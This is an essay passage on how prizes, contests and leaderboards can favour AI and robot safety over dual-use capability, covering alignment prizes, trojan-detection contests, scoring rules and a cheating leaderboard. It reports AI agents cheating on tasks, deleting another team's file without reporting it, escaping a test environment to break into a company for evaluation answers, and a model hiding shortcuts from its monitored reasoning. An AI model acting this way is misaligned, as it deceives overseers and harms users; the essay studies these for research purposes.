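The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. An attacker using the public version against a staffed company would have a harder time. Even so, the skill came from models that OpenAI built for general use and sells in competition with other companies, and DARPA's prizes can explain very little of it. Defenders can use the same models on their own code, so the outcome will depend heavily on how fast they can fix the flaws the models find.

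### Prizes for alignment research

Alignment research rarely has a list of right answers to score entries against, so judges have decided most of its prizes. In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, offered $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. If a thief put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the system could have enough information to work out that the diamond was gone, while a person watching the video would believe it was still there. A system trained by rewarding answers that seem right to people may learn to report what a person would believe instead of what it has worked out. The prize was for a training method that would avoid this.

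The Center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. For each proposed method, the judges looked for a case in which it would still produce a system that misleads people, and they found no complete solution. They said some entries contained new ideas or counterexamples, but most explored approaches the Center had already considered. They had not expected the proposals to be so alike. Theories of crowding predict such similarity, but it may also have arisen because the entrants had all read the same long report by the Center, which described several approaches and their faults.

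The prize probably did more to make the problem known than to solve it. Among the later researchers who took it up, for example, Mallen and colleagues trained language models in 2023 to give wrong answers in certain contexts, then tested whether the right answers could still be read from the models' internal workings. Such work seems to draw more on the Center's original report than on any winning proposal. The Center soon turned to a mathematical approach developed in-house.

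The Inverse Scaling Prize, also in 2022, came closer to having an objective test. Its organisers, led by Ian McKenzie and Ethan Perez, offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Such tasks could reveal faults that would get worse as companies built bigger models. The contest drew fewer than 100 entries over two rounds. The judges awarded $55,000 in total, giving 11 entries third prizes of $5,000 each, and decided that none deserved the $100,000 grand prize or a $20,000 second prize.

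One winning task had models judge whether a decision had been right, given the odds and the outcome. Suppose someone pays $5 for a 90 per cent chance of winning $100 and loses. It was a good bet, but larger models were more likely to call it a mistake because it had turned out badly. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google soon tested the 11 tasks on bigger models. They reported in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* that performance still fell with size on only four tasks, and that on six it fell and then rose again. OpenAI used the betting task in its 2023 report on GPT-4, and the model answered it almost perfectly. These follow-ups are good evidence that later research used the prize's results. They also suggest that the judges were right to hold back the large prizes, since most of the faults were temporary.

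The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has funded tests instead of solutions through its SafeBench contest, which offered $250,000 for new benchmarks that measure or reduce risks from AI. The contest attracted nearly 100 entries by early 2025 and awarded $50,000 each to three of them and $20,000 each to five. The top winners included AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can mislead an AI agent, and Cybench, which tests hacking skill. Government institutes in Britain and the United States had used both before the Center announced the awards, so for these two SafeBench worked much like a recognition prize. The researchers may have known about the contest when they started, but there is no sign that they would have done something else without it. Cybench also shows that safety money can pay for a measure of a dual-use capability, because a developer can use the score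 to warn about a model or to improve its hacking.

The Center also helped to organise two contests on trojans, behaviours secretly trained into a model that appear only when it receives a particular trigger. The prize pools were $50,000 in 2022 and $30,000 in 2023. In 2023 teams received a language model and a list of the hidden outputs, and had to find the triggers. Maloyan and colleagues, who took part, report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) that the best teams found inputs that produced the right outputs, but these were seldom the triggers the organisers had planted. Those teams scored about 0.16 out of 1 for matching the planted triggers, no better than submitting random sentences of a similar kind. This negative result was useful because it showed that a company that finds one way to set off a hidden behaviour cannot assume it has found the one an attacker would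 use.

### A public ranking of cheating

A safety leaderboard offers no prize money, so it can influence developers only through their reputation and sales. On 1 December 2026 the American company Gray Swan, which tests AI models and sells protection for them, launched one, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It covers 17 benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat, either by passing a task's check without doing what the user wanted or by breaking rules to finish the task.

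Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Cheating has also caused harm outside such tests. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a security evaluation.

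| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had three variants, each model would have 375 runs, and the top two models would differ by a single run. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to be chance.

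A different test could still rank the models differently. In July 2026 AISI published results from hacking exercises with clear rules. All five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI tested mostly older models on other tasks, so its results do not contradict Gray Swan's, but they show that a low rate on one test does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. AISI used an AI monitor to detect cheating and warned that the monitor may have missed some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on human or AI judges by planting shortcuts in the tasks and using a program to detect when an agent takes one.

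In early December 2026, Gray Swan's ranking was only days old, and no developer was known to have changed a model because of it. The ranking cannot have caused the low scores of the top models, since OpenAI had trained them before it was published. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, also built before then, cheated far less than the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers have reason to reduce cheating even without a ranking, because customers do not want an agent that deletes their colleagues' files.

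There does not seem to be a well-documented case of an earlier safety ranking changing a model either. Public pressure can change a model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days after users complained that it flattered them. But those complaints came from customers. The tracker could work in a similar way if companies consult it before choosing a model. Evidence of that would be a developer naming the ranking as a reason for retraining, or models improving faster on the ranked tests than on similar unpublished tests.

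### How much money safety contests offer

Apart from software defence, safety contests have been small.

| Contest | Main subject | Prize money |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, final (2025) | Finding and patching flaws | $8.5 million, plus $1.4 million for adoption |
| Cyber Grand Challenge, final (2016) | Attack and defence | $3.75 million |
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge (2022) | Alignment | $274,000 awarded |
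| Inverse Scaling Prize (2022) | Faults of larger models | $250,000 offered, $55,000 awarded |
| SafeBench (2024–25) | Safety benchmarks | $250,000 |
| Trojan detection (2022 and 2023) | Hidden behaviours | $80,000 |
| AIMO Prize (from 2023) | Mathematical reasoning | $10 million |
| ARC Prize (2024) | Abstract puzzles | Over $1 million |
| AI Grand Prix (2026) | Autonomous drone racing | $500,000 |
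| Pentagon drone-group contest (2026) | Software to command groups of drones | $100 million |

The four alignment and safety-research efforts in the table awarded about $660,000 in total, assuming the trojan contests paid out in full. The AIMO fund for mathematics is 15 times as large, and the Pentagon's drone contest is about 150 times as large. The newest safety contests have not closed the gap. DARPA's adoption prizes were the largest safety prizes that clearly opened in 2025, and no alignment prize worth millions seems to have opened in 2025 or 2026. Since September 2024, Gray Swan has held 19 public contests in which people try to defeat models' safeguards, the latest in November 2026, and has paid over $1 million in prizes.

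Prize money is a poor measure of total effort because grants and company salaries pay for most safety research, as they do for most work on capabilities. More prize money might not have helped much. The Inverse Scaling judges withheld $195,000 because no entry met their standard for the larger prizes. DARPA paid out only $830,000 of its $1.4 million for adoption because teams had completed too little work with the people who maintain and run the software.

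## Designing a contest that favours safety over dual-use capability

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge rewarded repairing a flaw more than finding one, yet its entrants' systems found more flaws than they repaired. Calling a competition a safety contest does not determine which capability it will advance. A sponsor who cares about the difference needs a test that a design can fail. One reasonable test is whether the contest would advance safety more than general or military ability, compared with what would have happened without it.

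### Judging whether a task favours safety

This test is based on differential technology development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. He thought that people could seldom block a technology for ever but could influence the order in which technologies arrive, so they should speed up the ones that protect against the dangers of the others.

The percentage by which a contest increases work on a capability is usually a better guide to its effect than the number of researcher-years it adds, because one more team in a crowded subject tends to repeat what others are doing. Suppose a robotics contest adds 70 researcher-years of work on fast movement and 30 on stopping safely near people. If companies were already putting 7,000 researcher-years into movement and 60 into safe stopping, the contest increased work on movement by 1 per cent and work on safe stopping by 50 per cent.

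People can also easily mistake a test of general ability for a test of safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how often this happens with AI models. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, including school mathematics and medical questions, into one number per model. They weighted the tests so that this number captured as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71 per cent. Then they measured how closely the models' ranking by general ability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 100 per cent when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −100 per cent when one is the reverse of the other.

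| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
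| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The ability tests agreed with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so TruthfulQA is statistically hard to distinguish from another ability test. About half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. Scores on TruthfulQA also rose with the computing power used in training, so a contest based on it would mostly have rewarded whoever could afford the biggest model. Dan Hendrycks, one of the researchers, helped create both WMDP, which passed the check, and ETHICS, which failed it, so the method does not seem biased towards the researchers' own work.

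A low correlation with ability is not enough to show that a score measures safety, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because a random score would also have one. A strongly negative correlation is a problem too. The WMDP benchmark treats ignorance as safety, so a team could win a contest based on it with a model that knows nothing. Such a contest needs a minimum standard of usefulness.

Small changes to a scoring formula can determine whether a contest tests safety or capability. Take calibration, which means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose model A is always 90 per cent confident and right 80 per cent of the time, while model B is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time. A scores 0.17 and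 B scores 0.24. Lower is better, so A wins even though only A is overconfident. If the organiser instead compares average confidence with average accuracy, A has an error of 0.10 and B has none, so B wins.

Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure based only on the confidence gap. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend the second measure. Contestants could exploit this measure too, because B gets a perfect result by repeating "60 per cent", even though users can't tell from this which answers to doubt. An organiser could prevent this by also requiring models to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

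Researchers can avoid much of the confusion by comparing safety methods on the same model, but Ren and colleagues point out that this practice tends to lapse once a benchmark becomes popular. A contest organiser can enforce it by giving every team the same model or robot, and can measure general ability before and after they work on it. If the safety score rises while general ability stays the same, the team has probably done what the sponsor wanted.

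The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so its figures need updating. Two years later, *Position* warned that nobody has shown that today's safety scores track the goals they stand for, a problem that updated figures would not fix. A low correlation with ability shows only that a benchmark measures something other than ability. The organiser still has to check that it measures safety, for example by comparing scores with accidents in real use.

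### How scoring rules divide a team's effort

Even if a contest measures safety well, entrants may neglect it in favour of whatever else the contest rewards. In a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, a worker divides her effort between tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others. If the tasks compete for her time, a bonus for the measurable one draws effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for instance, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. The employer may therefore do better to pay a flat salary. Contest organisers cannot follow that advice very far, because the reward they offer is almost entirely a bonus.

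Suppose a robot team has 100 units of effort to divide between speed and safety. A unit spent on speed earns 1 point, and a unit spent on safety earns 0.6, perhaps because judges notice only part of the improvement. If the team spends s units on safety and the organiser adds the two scores, its total is

(100 − s) + 0.6s = 100 − 0.4s,

which is highest when s is 0. Paying more for safety changes nothing until the rate passes 1 point per unit, when the team abandons speed instead.

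If the organiser multiplies the scores, the total is (100 − s) × 0.6s, which is highest when s is 50. The team now has to work on both capability and safety, because a zero on either makes the total zero. The low rate for safety no longer affects the best split, because it reduces every possible total by the same proportion.

The organiser cannot see effort, but it could also require a minimum of 24 safety points, which take 40 units of effort to earn. The team then puts 40 units into safety and 60 into speed. It never puts more into safety, because moving another unit there would lose a speed point and gain nothing. A sponsor who mainly wants safety gets a better result if the organiser reverses the rule, requiring 40 speed points, enough for a useful machine, and ranking the teams by safety.

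| Scoring rule | Units on speed | Units on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 100 | 0 |
| Multiply the scores | 50 | 50 |
| Require 24 safety points, rank by speed | 60 | 40 |
| Require 40 speed points, rank by safety | 40 | 60 |

Real teams get less from each extra unit of effort, so adding the scores would rarely lead them to put no effort into safety. Some work also serves both aims, such as improving a walking robot's balance. The more serious limitation is that none of these rules can correct for a poor measure of safety. If studying the judges' test earns 1.2 safety points per unit without making the robot any safer, a team whose scores are multiplied will still put 50 units into its safety score, but it will use them all to study the test.

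### Goals and minimum standards

The Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize, which ended in 2010, offered $10 million for cars that could travel 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. Its organisers promised in *About the Challenge* that the entries would be "real cars", suitable for production. They told the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, that the fastest car over two planned races would win, provided it met the limits on fuel use and emissions and carried the required safety equipment.

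According to Scientific American's *3 next-gen vehicles take the $10-million Automotive X PRIZE*, the limit for carbon dioxide was 200 grams per mile, so under the planned rules a car that emitted 100 grams had no advantage over one that emitted 199. The purpose of the contest was efficiency, but once a team had met the efficiency minimum, only speed could improve its rank. This made sense for showing that an efficient car need not be slow. A sponsor who wanted the cleanest possible car should have set a minimum speed and ranked by efficiency.

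An organiser could apply the same idea to the hotel tasks at Beijing's robot games. Every robot would have to finish a room within half an hour, and the winner would be the one that reacted best to people who stepped into its path.

Judges can undermine a contest's carefully chosen goal by weighing many criteria together. Challenge Works' *A Guide to Challenge Prizes* (2026) describes the Manchester Prize, a British AI contest whose judges considered innovation, impact, commercial viability, safety and technical feasibility. If judges trade such criteria off against each other, a good business plan can make up for weak safety, just as speed can when an organiser adds speed and safety scores together. Organisers can avoid this by making safety a condition of entry.

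### Changing the rules fairly

An organiser rarely gets every rule right at the start. For *Grand Innovation Prizes* (2012), Murray, Stern and colleagues followed the Automotive X Prize through interviews, surveys and direct observation. They concluded that economists and policymakers had underestimated how hard it is to specify a goal and had largely overlooked the work of governing a contest. MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012) reports that the contest began with one vehicle class and one race, and that the organisers later split it into two divisions and added two races.

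In *Governing Innovation Prizes*, Burstein and Murray (2014) used the same case to explain why this causes trouble. The organisers needed advice from car engineers, environmental scientists and safety experts to write the rules, but in a small field some of those experts may want to compete. Technical progress then made some rules obsolete. When the organisers changed them, competitors complained that the requirements kept shifting, and many suspected that the organisers were more flexible with some teams than with others.

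Challenge Works tells organisers to set the judging criteria in advance and stick to them, whereas Murray told MIT News that changes are almost inevitable. A safety contest can accommodate both views by fixing its definition of harm and its minimum safety standards, and letting other rules change through a procedure that the organiser publishes at the start. The definition and standards should stay fixed because the pressure to relax them will be greatest just before the final, when nobody wants to be left without competitors. DARPA, for example, softened its rule on falls before its humanoid final.

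Burstein and Murray also recommend openness, repeated consultation and a way to settle disputes. They compare this with the patent system, where an applicant can appeal to a court. In a safety contest, the person who hears appeals should have no stake in how impressive the final looks. The evidence comes mainly from one contest, but competitors' complaints about bias and late changes are credible because any contest with an uncertain technical goal will face the same choices.

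### Why the Loebner Prize rewarded tricks

In 1991 Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, sponsored a contest based on Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. Judges typed messages to hidden people and computer programs, ranked them from least to most human, and marked those they believed were people. Shieber (1994), who served as a referee, describes the event in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*.

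No program of the time could have passed Turing's original test, so the organisers made it easier. They limited each conversation to one topic and told the judges not to use "trickery or guile". Joseph Weintraub entered a program whose topic was "whimsical conversation", so its nonsensical answers could pass for whimsy. Five of the ten judges took it for a person, and it won the $1,500 prize. Three judges mistook a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare for a computer.

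Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later. The organisers' rules did not allow this, which protected the programs from the questions most likely to reveal how they worked. A safety contest needs judges who try hard to make each machine fail, and it should reward them when they succeed.

Loebner also insisted on awarding a prize every year. Shieber imagines a contest in 1492 for the highest human-powered flight. Somebody wins with springs on his shoes, and because the next contest is only a year away, everyone else builds bigger springs. Twenty-five years later, the organisers announce that flight has made no progress. He contrasts this with the Kremer prize, which the British industrialist Henry Kremer established in 1959 for human-powered flight around a half-mile figure of eight. The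 necessary science existed, but nobody was actively building such aircraft, and no team won until 1977. A safety sponsor should likewise be willing to withhold prizes, as the Inverse Scaling judges did with their largest ones.

*Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016) reports that Loebner defended his contest as a way to measure the state of the art. That defence is weak because the 1991 results reflected the choice of topic as much as the technology. The organisers later dropped the topic limit, but entrants could still use a persona to excuse a program's poor answers. *Human-Computer Conversation* reports that the 1998 winner posed as a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island.

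Shieber went further and argued that any test easy enough for the programs of his day would reward tricks. He preferred recognition prizes for promising research. DARPA's speech-recognition contests suggest that he was too pessimistic, since the statistical methods that won them proved useful well beyond the tests. But those contests scored programs on recordings that the teams had never heard, whereas Loebner's entrants could choose their own subject.

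### Hidden tests

Robot contests can keep conditions secret too. *Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions* (Serra, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) describes, from the organisers' point of view, a contest that the European robotics research network euROBIN held in Nancy in November 2024. In the industrial league, teams had been able to practise on the electronic task board used in the contest, and referees suspected that this had encouraged solutions that fitted only that board. In the household league, robots that struggled with cupboards and dishwashers in the kitchen their team had chosen did even worse in kitchens that the referees picked at random.

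A hidden test should vary the conditions that matter for safety, such as lighting, floor surface and how suddenly a person appears, but organisers should tell teams in advance what counts as harm. Otherwise a team can fairly complain that it lost because of a surprise rule. Organisers also have to budget for new hidden tests after each round, because teams learn from their scores and talk to each other.

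### Penalties for harm

At euROBIN, robots lost points for collisions, but the score for each step of a task could not fall below zero. Once a robot had lost all its points for a step, further collisions during that step carried no penalty. A serious collision should therefore affect the whole run or exclude the team from the prizes.

A contest should deduct far fewer points for an emergency stop than for the collision it prevents. Suppose a collision loses a team 10 points and a stop loses it 2. An operator who wants to win will press the stop button whenever she thinks the chance of a collision is above 20 per cent. If a stop also loses 10 points, she will press the button only when she is certain of a collision. This helps to explain the hesitation that judges saw at the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, where using the stop ended the run.

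Penalties can also encourage teams to hide faults. No contest seems to have measured this, but a Google training run offers an analogy. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A team of engineers has a reputation to protect and may be honest anyway, but it faces a similar temptation if it loses points for every fault it reports.

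An organiser can make reporting faults a better strategy than hiding them. Suppose a team loses 1 point for each fault it reports and 10 for each hidden fault that inspectors find. If inspectors find 5 per cent of hidden faults, a team loses half a point on average by hiding one, so a team that cares only about its score will keep quiet. If they find 20 per cent, the average loss rises to 2 points and the team does better to report. Raising the penalty to 40 points would have the same effect at the lower detection rate, but better inspections are fairer because the larger penalty would also ruin the scores of teams that had simply missed a fault.

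### Cooperation, entry and publication

Safety tools are most useful when many people adopt them, but teams in an ordinary contest have no reason to help their rivals. Serra and colleagues tried to encourage sharing in the euROBIN contest. Before it began, teams uploaded 90 modules, including software, data and hardware, to a shared website. A team that completed a step with another team's module received ten times the usual points, and 25 per cent of those points went to the module's developers.

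The rule produced a lot of sharing. At first the industrial teams had no links with the other leagues, but by the end exchanges connected all three leagues. Of the 16 people who answered a survey, 11 said their team had used someone else's module. But teams preferred easy items, such as maps, models of furniture and speech software. They seldom borrowed software that controlled motors, because it depended on the particular robot. This was sensible, since the bonus was the same for a map as for a complex controller. But the preference for easy items is discouraging for safety, because collision-avoiding controllers are hard to transfer. Organisers could offer a larger bonus for difficult modules, although they would then have to judge difficulty.

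A bonus this large can also outweigh a safety penalty. Suppose a step earns 10 points and a collision loses 3. A team that uses its own software and has no collisions gets 10. A team that borrows a module and has a collision gets (10 − 3) × 10, or 70, and keeps 52.5 after the module's developers receive their share. Awarding the bonus only for runs without collisions would solve this. The organisers also relied on teams to declare which modules they had used, and found the claims hard to audit. Automatic records of module use would make the claims easier to check.

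Choosing who may enter involves a similar trade-off. The Automotive X Prize attracted 111 teams, including garage inventors, families and school pupils, and such variety is valuable when nobody knows the best approach. For a dual-use subject, an organiser can keep entry open but restrict access to dangerous material. Teams could send their software to the organiser's computers and receive a score without seeing the attack examples used to test it. Only finalists who had passed a background check would work with the dangerous material.

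As with military drones, the case for publishing test methods and failures is stronger than the case for publishing working code. Repair tools are an exception, because they mostly help defenders. Requiring teams to publish everything is simple and attracts researchers, but it does not account for these differences. It can also exclude companies. Several euROBIN teams could not share modules that contained proprietary code.

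### Who buys the result

Challenge Works advises sponsors to look for a route to adoption before they launch a prize, ideally with customers already waiting. If an army is the only buyer for a dual-use technology, a company that has won with a safer robot will adapt it for the army. A sponsor could recruit hospitals, insurers or warehouse operators before the contest and let them help write the minimum standards. Insurers are promising partners because they pay for accidents, though they may care little about harms that nobody can claim for.

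A long trial with the intended users can also show whether a winning machine works outside the contest. In 2014 Challenge Works launched an £8 million prize for a test that would tell doctors within an hour whether a patient had a bacterial infection, so that they could avoid prescribing unnecessary antibiotics. It paid the prize in 2024, after extensive validation in British doctors' surgeries. This account comes from Challenge Works itself and does not show what the winning company would have done without the prize. Requiring such a trial is still a good rule for safety technology, which has to work in everyday use to protect people.

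### Objections and replies

*Position* warns against settling on a definition of alignment too early, and the warning applies to prizes as well as leaderboards. It is a good reason not to offer a large prize for "alignment", but a much weaker argument against contests for narrower goals, such as stopping a robot before it touches a person. For goals between these two, a sponsor can pay for better measures, as SafeBench did, and offer a prize for high scores only after independent researchers have tried to break those measures. An expiry date on every measure would also give the organisers a regular occasion to replace it.

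Safe machines are also more usable as weapons. Sponsors can choose features with a smaller military benefit, such as joints that give way on contact or a limit on force near people, which are valuable in a hospital but almost useless on an attack drone. They can also ask what currently stops an army from using the machine. A contest in reliability will help an army held back by unreliable machines, whatever the sponsor intends, but will matter less to one held back by price or range. Some safety work would remove the obstacle to military use, and is better done without a public contest, or not at all.

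Prize money is also small compared with what companies can earn from sales. A company that would lose $50 million in sales by delaying a product for safety checks will not delay it for a $1 million prize. Teams will sometimes spend more than they can win, as three did in the Automotive X Prize, mostly using their own money or that of friends and family. Many teams said they had entered for publicity, new markets or fun, but a contest in monitoring software would offer less of all three. Safety prizes are therefore most useful for things that companies have little reason to build, such as shared tests and tools for users who cannot pay, and are unlikely to change a large company's main product.

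Finally, a contest, even one about safety, may speed up a race between companies or countries by showing investors and governments what is possible. If robots have half as many accidents per hour but the good publicity leads people to use them three times as much, the number of accidents rises by half. A company could also advertise a safety award to justify an early release. Ren and colleagues describe how companies already present gains in ability as gains in safety to improve their image. Organisers can reduce the danger, but not remove it, by using machines that already exist, ranking teams only on safety and publishing failures as prominently as successes. If a capability is still unproven and clearly dangerous, the risk of advertising it is reason enough not to hold a contest.

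### Grants, purchase commitments and regulation

Grants are a better choice than prizes for questions that nobody can yet score. They let a researcher spend years finding out what a good explanation of a neural network would contain, and they can fund sensitive work without publicity. Challenge Works counts publicity among the advantages of prizes over grants and ordinary purchasing, but it can be a drawback for a dual-use subject. Grants can also fail to favour safety. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers may describe ordinary capability work as safety research because that is what funders want to hear. Prizes are not necessarily cheaper to administer. Murray told MIT News that governments know a grant system is expensive to run but "think that prizes come for free".

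In a purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay a set price for a set quantity of a product that meets a stated standard. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in this way for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The pledge paid mainly for expanding the supply of vaccines that companies had already developed, so it provides little evidence about whether such promises lead to new inventions. For safety, the main attraction is that the buyer pays only when people get the product. A group of hospitals could promise to buy 1,000 robots that pass a stopping test, but it would then be paying for the robots' general abilities too. To favour safety, the group could offer a fixed premium over the ordinary price for robots that pass the test.

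Regulation applies even to companies that would never enter a contest, and only law can restrict who may use the resulting technology. Regulators usually want proof that a requirement is achievable before they impose it. US regulators required electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, on new cars from the 2012 model year, after carmakers had sold it for more than a decade. Where companies have no commercial reason to develop a safety feature, a contest could show that it is achievable and provide the first version of a test for it. The regulator should then have independent laboratories repeat the test before adopting it because, as *Position* points out, a flawed measure is far harder to change once it is law.
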